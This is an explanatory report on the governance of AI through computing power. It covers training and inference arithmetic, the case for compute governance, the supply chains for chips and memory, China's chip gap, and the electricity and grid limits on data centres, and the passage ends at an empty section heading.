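# Chips, Electricity and Computing Power in the Governance of AI

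## What computing power is and why governments try to govern it

Computing power, usually called compute, is the arithmetic that machines perform to train and run AI systems. The word can mean either the total number of operations a job takes or the number a machine can do each second. Developers of advanced AI have needed far more compute every year since about 2010. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute of notable systems doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over thirteen years. Better chips explain only part of that growth, since the number of operations a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. The rest came from developers spending more money and connecting more chips together.

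The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, the European Union places duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set size, and several governments pay for computing centres that their own researchers can use. Researchers call these policies compute governance, a term that also covers proposals nobody has tried at scale, such as chips that stop working when a digital licence expires.

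### Training and inference

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. During training, a program feeds the model text cut into tokens (short words or pieces of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to answer a user's question, one token at a time, without changing the weights.

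A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service produces an enormous number of them. Sastry and colleagues collected company estimates from before ChatGPT, in which Nvidia and Amazon's cloud division already put inference at 80 to 90% of the work, and Google put it at 60% of the energy its machine learning used. Inference now needs more compute because reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The course provider BlueDot explains that this moves part of the compute behind a capable system from training to use. Developers also need compute for experiments that never become products, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts research as a separate use, alongside training and inference.

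### Counting operations

The basic unit of computing is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Many writers call the speed "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with FLOP, much like kilowatts with kilowatt-hours.

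For a language model there is a simple way to estimate the total. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reasoned as follows. To process one token, the model multiplies a value by each weight and adds the result to a running sum, so each weight costs two operations and the whole pass costs about 2N. Training then requires a second pass, backwards through the network, to work out how each weight should change. That costs about twice as much, or 4N. The sum is 6N per token, and over the whole text

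C ≈ 6ND.

The estimate leaves out some of the work of relating each token to earlier ones. The omitted work was small for the 1,024-token passages that Kaplan and colleagues used, but it grows with passage length. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N must count only the active parameters. The estimate remains the standard rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, builds on it.

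A real case is Chinchilla, the model that Google's DeepMind laboratory described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C was about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The point of the paper was that earlier models had been too big for the amount of text they saw. For the budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, the researchers predicted that a model a quarter of the size with four times the text would do better, and Chinchilla did. The rule that came out of this work is about 20 tokens per parameter. Put D = 20N into the formula and a run of 10^26 FLOP yields a model of roughly 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. (The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because each token of every answer costs about 2N.)

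What does the extra compute buy? The Chinchilla researchers fitted a formula for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, to more than 400 training runs:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

By this formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.94, and the 10^26 model's is about 1.80 with 170 times the compute. Loss falls smoothly and predictably, but a small reduction takes far more compute. Loss is also only an indirect guide to what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on a particular task can jump suddenly as models grow, although other researchers attribute some of the jumps to how the tests are scored.

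### A training run in days and megawatts

Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s wants to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, required developers to report runs of that size. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia lists its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips weights that are zero. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so the figure is half that, about 989 trillion. Together, the 100,000 chips could do 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second.

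Chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed. They sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, and while engineers replace broken parts. A run's utilisation is the share of that maximum it achieves. At 40% utilisation, the cluster does about 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and finishes the run in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. At 30%, it would take 39 days. A run in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, would take about 15 days at 40% utilisation.

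A second way to calculate the total is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, calls this the hardware-based approach and 6ND the parameter-based one. An inspector who has both figures can check one against the other.

The same numbers can be used to estimate the run's electricity use. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 chips alone draw up to 70 megawatts. An eight-chip server, which also contains processors, fans and power supplies, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 12,500 servers need about 128 megawatts. Cooling, storage and the network between servers need additional power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, which gives 140 megawatts. That leaves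 only 12 megawatts for everything outside the servers, which seems low, and the total at full load may be closer to 150. Even at 140 megawatts, the run uses about 98 gigawatt-hours over its 29 days, and the site draws about as much power as a hundred thousand American homes.

The run also takes 70 million chip-hours. Renting them would cost about $390 million at $5.60 an hour, the cloud price that Sastry and colleagues used in early 2024.

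Few large owners have only H100s, so analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, without sparsity, by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The cluster in the example would have been less than 1% of that stock.

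### Why arithmetic speed is only part of the story

An H100-equivalent measures how much arithmetic a chip can do per second. A chip that scores well on this measure can still be slow, because it also has to hold the model's weights (memory capacity) and move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic (memory bandwidth).

The problem is clearest in inference, which Ma and Patterson (2026) divide into two phases in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The chip first processes the whole question at once, a phase called prefill, and how fast it can do arithmetic is often the limit. It then produces the answer one token at a time, a phase called decode, in which each new token depends on the one before. The chip must read the weights from memory again for every token.

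A model of Chinchilla's size occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two chips. Each chip can read 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, so the pair takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights once. The arithmetic for one token, 140 billion operations, would take them only 0.07 milliseconds at full speed, so with a single user the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Providers reduce this waste by serving many users with each reading of the weights. But the chips must also store intermediate results for each user's conversation, and these grow with its length. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that these results can take up as much memory as the model itself, and broadly concludes that memory limits these systems more than arithmetic does.

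The arithmetic speed of chips has long been growing faster than their memory bandwidth. According to Ma and Patterson, between 2012 and 2022 the speed of Nvidia's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold. Makers of AI chips respond by placing stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. This matters to regulators because two chips with the same FLOP per second can differ a good deal in usefulness. Nvidia's H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more and faster memory, yet it counts as one H100-equivalent.

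Memory also determines the smallest machine that can run a given model. The 900-billion-parameter model from the example would fill the memory of about 23 H100s at two bytes per weight. A developer needs 100,000 chips to train it in a month, but someone with a copy of the weights needs only about two dozen to run it, and much of the argument for governing compute depends on that difference.

### The case for governing compute

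The first full account of why a government might start with the hardware to govern AI was a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes. Others had made parts of the case before, and the paper credits Tim Hwang with an early outline in 2018.

AI development needs data, algorithms, compute, and skilled people to put them together. A government could try to influence AI through any of these. The paper rates compute high on four properties that make regulation feasible, and rates none of the other inputs high on any of them.

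A large computing cluster is detectable because it fills buildings the size of several football fields, needs permits and a power connection, and shows up in satellite images. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing, as the paper acknowledges, and a determined state might build one underground.

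Computing power is also excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and a chip busy with one job is unavailable for another. Algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method, and once a method or a set of weights is public, copying it costs almost nothing.

Computing power is also quantifiable. As the preceding arithmetic illustrates, inspectors can count chips, look up their speeds and work out what a cluster could train. Nobody can measure talent this way. The last of the four properties is a concentrated supply chain. At the time of the paper, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, one Dutch company, ASML, made the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre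 GPU design.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how AI is used, as they do with most products, but think such rules are insufficient for the worst risks. A finished model can run on few chips, thieves can steal its weights, and a single harmful output, such as the design of a pathogen, can spread well beyond the computer that produced it. Developers have to assemble a great deal of hardware to train a model, so regulators have the best chance of noticing them at that stage.

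The paper describes three ways governments could use computing power to govern AI. Visibility means knowing who is developing what. Cloud companies could report very large customers, and a registry could follow each advanced chip from factory to owner. BlueDot gives the example of a treaty that bans training above a certain size, which the parties could check by looking for large clusters. Allocation means changing who gets compute, whether by giving academics public computing centres or by denying chips to other countries through export controls. Bolder versions include a cap on yearly chip production, or a reserve that buys new chips and releases them gradually. Enforcement means making rules hold. A cloud provider could cut off a customer who breaks them, or a chip could lose performance once its licence lapses. The most drastic idea in the paper is to require cryptographic approval from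 several parties before a very large training run can start, much as some locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person.

The authors disagree about which of these would be wise, and they call the measures built into hardware highly speculative. They also warn of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and excessive concentration of power. Their main proposed safeguard is to exempt ordinary computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. BlueDot compares this approach to the treatment of americium, a radioactive material that is strictly licensed in large quantities but is also used in household smoke detectors.

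Besides safety, governments have a strategic motive for governing computing power. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likens compute to oil in the Second World War, when the Allies had plenty and Germany and Japan were short of it. A government that reasons this way wants chips for itself and may want to deny them to rivals, whatever it thinks about dangerous models. The same four properties of compute serve both safety and strategic aims.

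### What the case assumes

The argument depends on facts about technology and industry that Sastry and colleagues acknowledge could change. One assumption is that dangerous capability requires a great deal of compute. If a small model could do comparable harm, a rule that covers only large training runs would miss it. Sastry and colleagues expect the compute needed for any fixed level of ability to fall each year as algorithms improve, while the most advanced models continue to need more. Their case is therefore strongest for dangers that appear first in the most advanced models.

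A second assumption is that the compute has to be in few places. A hundred thousand chips on one site are hard to hide, but the same chips spread across a thousand buildings, or a finished model on millions of phones, would give an inspector much less to look for. A third is that the chips come from few firms, in countries willing to act together. Export controls and licences built into hardware depend most on this third assumption, because a buyer with another supplier can ignore them. Compute thresholds depend mostly on the first assumption and data centre monitoring on the second, so a change that makes one of these policies ineffective may leave another working.

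## How the chip supply limits AI capacity

Making one AI chip takes at least five companies, and several of them have few or no rivals. An American firm usually designs the chip, a Taiwanese firm makes it with Dutch machines, a Korean or American firm supplies the memory, and other manufacturers build the finished chip into servers. In late 2026 the companies at most of these steps have more orders than they can fill, so the number of chips that reach data centres depends mainly on how fast factories can expand.

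### From design to data centre

The finished device is a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and each stack of HBM is made of memory dies. As Epoch AI explains, both rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine copper wiring carries data between them. A logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, about the size of a large postage stamp, so designers who want a faster chip put more dies in each package. Nvidia's Blackwell has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM.

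Nvidia is still the largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that it takes 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 and 44% in 2027, which gives a rough idea of its position. Its competitors include AMD, Google and Amazon, the last two of which design chips for their own data centres. Even Nvidia takes time to bring out a new generation. It introduced Blackwell in late 2024 and Rubin in the second half of 2026, and it plans to ship Feynman in 2028.

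Factories make the dies by using light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. Export rules keep those machines out of China, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore has to use older machines and print a single layer in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Rubin fits about 224 million.

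TSMC, still the dominant manufacturer, has kept its capital spending near the top of a range of $52–56 billion, according to the think tank CEPA. Spending adds capacity only slowly, because a new factory for advanced chips takes years to build and equip.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three companies. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung earned 50% and 33% of HBM revenue, and the American firm Micron earned 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. The same three firms dominate DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, which is stacked to make HBM. Counterpoint expects most major new memory factories to start production only in 2028, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

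Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on the interposer. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts CoWoS capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028. Packaging lines are quicker to add than chip factories, though the equipment still takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, as Chen reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

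Doubling the number of wafers won't double the number of packaged chips, because the packages are growing. On TSMC's roadmap, the largest package grows from 5.5 times the maximum die size in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. If every package grew that much, twice as many wafers would yield about a fifth fewer packages, each with far more silicon.

Finally, Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta mount the packages on circuit boards and build servers. Nvidia now sells racks in which 72 chips work as one unit, and Epoch AI notes that these racks caused manufacturing problems. Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay servers. Broadcom, which helps other companies design AI chips, has named optical components and printed circuit boards as limits on supply, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

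### The bottleneck in late 2026

The most important shortages are in memory and in TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging. On the available figures, TSMC's capacity probably determined how many AI chips could be finished in 2026, and memory looks like the tighter limit for 2027.

Reports from throughout the second half of the year consistently describe shortages at TSMC. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in July that packaging capacity was still very short (Wang, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, 2026). In September, capacity for the company's two most advanced manufacturing processes, 3nm and 2nm, was short too (Chen, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, 2026). In early December, Broadcom still needed more wafers than it was getting.

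HBM, by contrast, became cheaper in the first half of the year. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that its average price in the second quarter was below the previous year's, while ordinary DRAM prices surged. This suggests that HBM was not the main obstacle at the time, although the ageing of HBM3E and delays to its successor, HBM4, caused part of the fall.

The outlook for 2027 is different because TSMC can install more packaging equipment within a year, while memory makers are waiting for factories that open in 2028. Nvidia has the world's largest allocation of HBM, but Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because memory is expensive and scarce.

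Price rises are a poor guide to which product is scarcer. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a small rise compared with those in the memory market, where prices have multiplied. TSMC seems to handle excess demand mostly by choosing whose orders to fill, while memory makers have also raised prices sharply.

### The memory shortage

World DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. Manufacturers shipped only about 4% more bits in the quarter, so almost all of the increase came from prices. A common memory chip, the 16-gigabit DDR5, cost $8.70 on contract in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. The average DRAM price was $1.90 per gigabit, roughly double the peak of the last major boom in 2018.

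HBM started the shortage, but ordinary memory is now the bigger part of it. AI agents spend much of their time running programs, searching files and calling other software, and this work runs on a server's general-purpose processor (CPU). Counterpoint estimates that cloud providers used to install one CPU for every four AI chips and now install one for every two. Each CPU also needs more memory. In Nvidia's Rubin racks, each has 1.5 terabytes, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

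A gigabit of HBM takes up more factory capacity than a gigabit of ordinary DRAM, yet TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that the two sell at nearly the same price. Memory makers will want a higher price for HBM before they give it more capacity, and analysts expect them to get it. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At $4 per gigabit, the 288 gigabytes of memory on a chip like Nvidia's B300 would cost about $9,200. Epoch AI puts the price of the whole B300 at roughly $40,000.

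Rising memory prices are already changing what cloud companies get for their money. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage account for 47% of the big cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and will account for 68% in 2027, and forecasts that their total capital spending will grow by half over the same period. If both forecasts are right, spending on everything else, including buildings, power equipment and the rest of each server, would fall by about 9%. The 68% figure looks high to me only if prices stop rising soon, and forecasters disagree about whether they will.

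TrendForce said on 6 November that price increases would speed up in early 2027. On 18 November, it said they would slow from 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026 to 5% or less per quarter by the second half of 2027. TrendForce did not predict a fall in prices in either forecast.

### Who gets chips and who waits

When a product is this scarce, who gets it depends on contracts as well as price. Large buyers sign agreements, often lasting several years, that reserve a share of future output. They can also pay in advance, which gives the supplier money for new equipment and the buyer a firmer claim on what that equipment produces. In the memory market, these contracts also protect buyers from price rises. TrendForce estimates that price caps apply to about half of all DRAM purchases (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). North American cloud companies signed such contracts and then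 ordered more server memory beyond what those contracts covered.

Buyers without long contracts compete for the remaining supply. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects total shipments to grow in the last quarter of 2026. Han's sources seem most likely to mean the supply left for buyers without long contracts, in which case the two forecasts could both be right.

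Phone and PC makers are among those waiting for memory chips. 蘇 reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (2026) that memory companies keep moving production lines to server memory, which earns more, and that TrendForce expects supply for PCs may shrink in 2027. Phone and PC shipments have already fallen by about 20%. Samsung, which sells both memory and phones, made a record operating profit of about $80 billion in the third quarter, while its phone and network division made a loss.

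Nvidia and Apple hold most of TSMC's advanced capacity, according to Chen's supply-chain sources, and Amazon has recently obtained more. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of packaging to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall, as Yang reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026). These allocations determine which chips get made. Nvidia and the other designers then choose which customers to supply, so a well-funded newcomer can still end up behind companies that ordered earlier and in larger quantities.

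### China's position

Chinese AI developers have a much smaller domestic supply of AI chips. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia in both the number and the speed of its chips, according to Epoch AI's median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
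| Peak speed on 4-bit numbers (Ascend 950 and B300), operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 13.5 × 10^15 |
| Memory bandwidth (Ascend 950DT and B300) | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

Huawei's output in 2026 is thus less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. Estimates of Huawei's production have varied widely. Jeffrey Kessler, a US official cited by CEPA, said in mid-2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. Foreign parts may explain some of the difference, since many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

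Memory is now Huawei's main constraint. Of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, only about 240,000 use Chinese-made HBM. Another 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and 750,000, all Ascend 950PRs, use none. The 950PR has slower memory, so Huawei designed it for prefill, where bandwidth matters least.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing speed from each gigabyte, for a total gap of about 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory falls to 11 times, but its lead in speed per gigabyte rises to 9 times, which leaves a gap of about 100 times. More memory would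 help Huawei, but its slower chips would increasingly limit its output. Even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic HBM supply through smuggling, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

These figures leave out Huawei's Chinese competitors and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent. They also measure arithmetic performance, and if memory bandwidth were used instead, Huawei's share in 2028 would be about 3%.

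*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used sales figures to infer which chips were installed. They estimated that the campus had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

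Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. This estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or very roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips in total by the end of March 2026. Together they equal some 690,000 H100s, which is less than the capacity of Colossus 2 alone.

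The weaker chips at Horinger also need more electricity to do the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. An H100 server draws at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient. China has abundant energy and can tolerate some of this inefficiency, but extra power can't make up for chips that Huawei is unable to produce.

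Chinese developers have found Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use for inference than for training. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, tried to train its R2 model on them but returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers failed to complete a run. DeepSeek does use the chips to serve users, and said in December 2026 that the Ascend 950 handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese demand is so strong, Shilov reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

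### Leverage and fragility

A government gains leverage over a supply chain when it has authority over a supplier that buyers can't replace. The Netherlands can stop a Chinese chipmaker from buying extreme ultraviolet machines because no other company sells them. The United States can bargain with access to Nvidia's chips for a similar reason. CEPA argues that large allocations now resemble agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation more than ordinary trade. When Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced chips a year, the talks covered where the chips would be, who would run them and what obligations would come with them. A country that dislikes such terms has few other suppliers to choose from, because Huawei keeps its chips in China.

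Export controls can take time to work. Before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out only in 2026, which would mean the controls took about two years to fully affect production. The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to develop replacements. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, raised its share of world DRAM revenue from 4% to 10% in the year to mid-2026, and analysts expect it to use 20 times as many wafers for HBM at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025.

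The same concentration makes the supply fragile. An earthquake, a blockade or a war that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan would cut off most of the world's new AI chips, and competitors could not replace them for years. Memory depends almost as heavily on South Korea, whose two manufacturers earn more than 80% of HBM revenue. A government that relies on a chokepoint as a policy tool therefore has a strong interest in keeping it safe, but building spare factories in other countries weakens the chokepoint by giving buyers more suppliers.

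The United States and its allies do not control every chokepoint in the chip supply chain. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) notes that democracies depend on other countries for critical minerals, and recommends that they develop alternative supplies together. Until they do, a rival that is denied chips could respond by withholding these minerals.

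## How electricity and data-centre sites limit AI capacity

AI chips need a building, a cooling system and a lot of electricity to run. A one-gigawatt site, which uses about the output of a large nuclear reactor, could run roughly 700,000 H100s. The world generates enough electricity for many such sites, but often not where or when developers want it. The wait for a grid connection therefore strongly influences where AI companies build and how fast they can expand.

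### Electricity use now and in 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets, estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. For scale, a constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh a year. Electricity use rose 17% from 2024 across all data centres and 50% at those that focus on AI, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

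In April, the IEA projected in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres would use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3% of world demand. Kitson reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) that the agency's newest projection, from its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, is about 1,000 TWh. The gap between the two may be smaller than it looks, because the IEA already expected in April that power plants would generate more than 1,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, presumably to cover losses in power lines.

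AI-focused sites account for about 465 TWh of the April projection, more than three times what they used in 2025. That implies they used about 150 TWh in 2025, so their share of data-centre electricity would rise from just under a third to about half. These figures are only a rough guide to how much electricity AI itself uses, since ordinary data centres run some AI too.

### Why projections differ

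The November figure comes from the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Evans explains in *IEA* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that this scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed and leaves out pledges without firm policies behind them. The figure would be different under other assumptions.

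Planned projects add up to a much higher figure. In December 2024, large customers waiting to connect to the Texas grid had asked for 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. By January 2026 the queue had passed 230 GW, while the state's record demand is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers will never build many of these projects. A company that doesn't know which site will get power first has good reason to apply for several.

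The IEA instead starts from industry projections of AI chip shipments and calculates how much power the servers will draw, so a shortage of chips lowers its estimate. It cites analysts who think high-bandwidth memory production can support about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Its own central projection is about 20 GW a year by 2030.

Forecasters also have to guess what people will use AI for. Google says the median text prompt to its Gemini model takes 0.24 watt-hours. Even at 1 watt-hour each, ten billion prompts a day would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume now. But by the IEA's very rough estimate, an AI agent that reasons through a task in several steps might use 50 watt-hours in the chips alone, and ten billion such tasks a day would use more than 180 TWh a year. Efficiency is also changing quickly. Google reported a 33-fold fall in energy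 per prompt over a single year, although cheaper answers also encourage people to ask more questions.

In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* put data-centre electricity consumption at 945 TWh in 2030 in its central projection, and the agency's highest case had consumption tripling. The central projection has barely changed since, despite a year of record spending. The IEA now considers the high case less likely before 2030 because developers can't get chips, electrical equipment and grid connections fast enough. It sees more potential for consumption to exceed projections after that.

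### What a gigawatt site needs

A developer first needs land. Of the 21 very large American AI sites that the IEA examined, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, even though training doesn't have to happen near users. Existing clusters offer workers, fibre-optic cables and a strong grid. Local authorities then have to grant permits, and residents may object to noise, water use or generator exhaust. There is no typical waiting time for a permit, because approval can be quick if nobody objects, but a dispute can end the project.

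The next step is the grid connection. The grid operator studies whether the network can carry the new load without overloading lines elsewhere, and what upgrades would be needed. The IEA reports that waits for a connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. A data centre takes only two to three years, or less, to bring into operation.

The site also needs transformers, which lower the transmission line's voltage to a level the equipment can use. They take two to three years to arrive. Supplying power inside the building is also getting harder because each rack draws so much. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, and the IEA expects the Rubin generation to reach 600. Designers are responding with higher voltages and direct current. The new equipment depends heavily on China, which supplies 99% of the world's refined gallium and makes almost all of the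 most common type of grid battery.

Data centres also need power plants to supply them. Technology companies sign many long-term contracts with wind and solar farms, but the farms may be far from the data centre and may not produce power when the data centre needs it. The data centre then runs on whatever electricity the local grid supplies, often generated from gas or coal. New gas turbines take about five years to arrive. Companies have announced 45 GW of small modular reactors for data centres, and the first should start operating around 2030.

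Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, and evaporating water is a cheap way to remove it. Each litre that evaporates carries away about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a one-gigawatt site that relied on evaporation alone would use about 36 million litres a day at full load. Closed cooling loops with large fans use far less water but usually more electricity.

Developers can work on most of the steps in building a data centre at once, so the slowest step determines when it opens. In crowded areas, that step is usually the grid connection.

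### Why developers generate their own power

Some developers avoid the queue by building gas turbines beside the data centre. The largest project so far to rely mainly on its own generation is in Tennessee. Its operator installed more than 400 megawatts of turbines in 2024 and 2025, then cut back when a 150-megawatt grid connection came online. Developers have plans for over 100 gigawatts of such plants worldwide, mostly in the United States. When the IEA checked 50 gigawatts of them against satellite images from February 2026, three-quarters showed no sign of construction.

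On-site power is expensive because turbines break down and need maintenance. Data-centre operators typically aim for no more than about five minutes without power a year, but a single turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time. A developer therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to supply 1 GW reliably. The IEA estimates that power from less reliable turbines costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour over the life of the plant. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power.

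For a one-gigawatt site at 70% of full load, that difference is between $740 million and $980 million a year. The site and its chips cost $40 to $50 billion, so the extra each year is only about 2% of the investment, and a developer who can open a year earlier may find it well worth paying. But turbines also have long waiting lists. The main manufacturers can make 50 to 60 GW a year, and customers in the United States alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025. The IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough for 6 to 13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity.

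Data centres use batteries and capacitors to absorb rapid swings in power demand. The thousands of chips in a training run start and stop calculating together, and in one documented case the load of a data-centre block rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, faster than any turbine can respond. Batteries can also power a site during the hours when the grid is under most strain. This makes it easier for a grid operator to offer a "non-firm" connection, which gives the customer power sooner in return for agreeing to draw less when asked.

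### Where electricity is short

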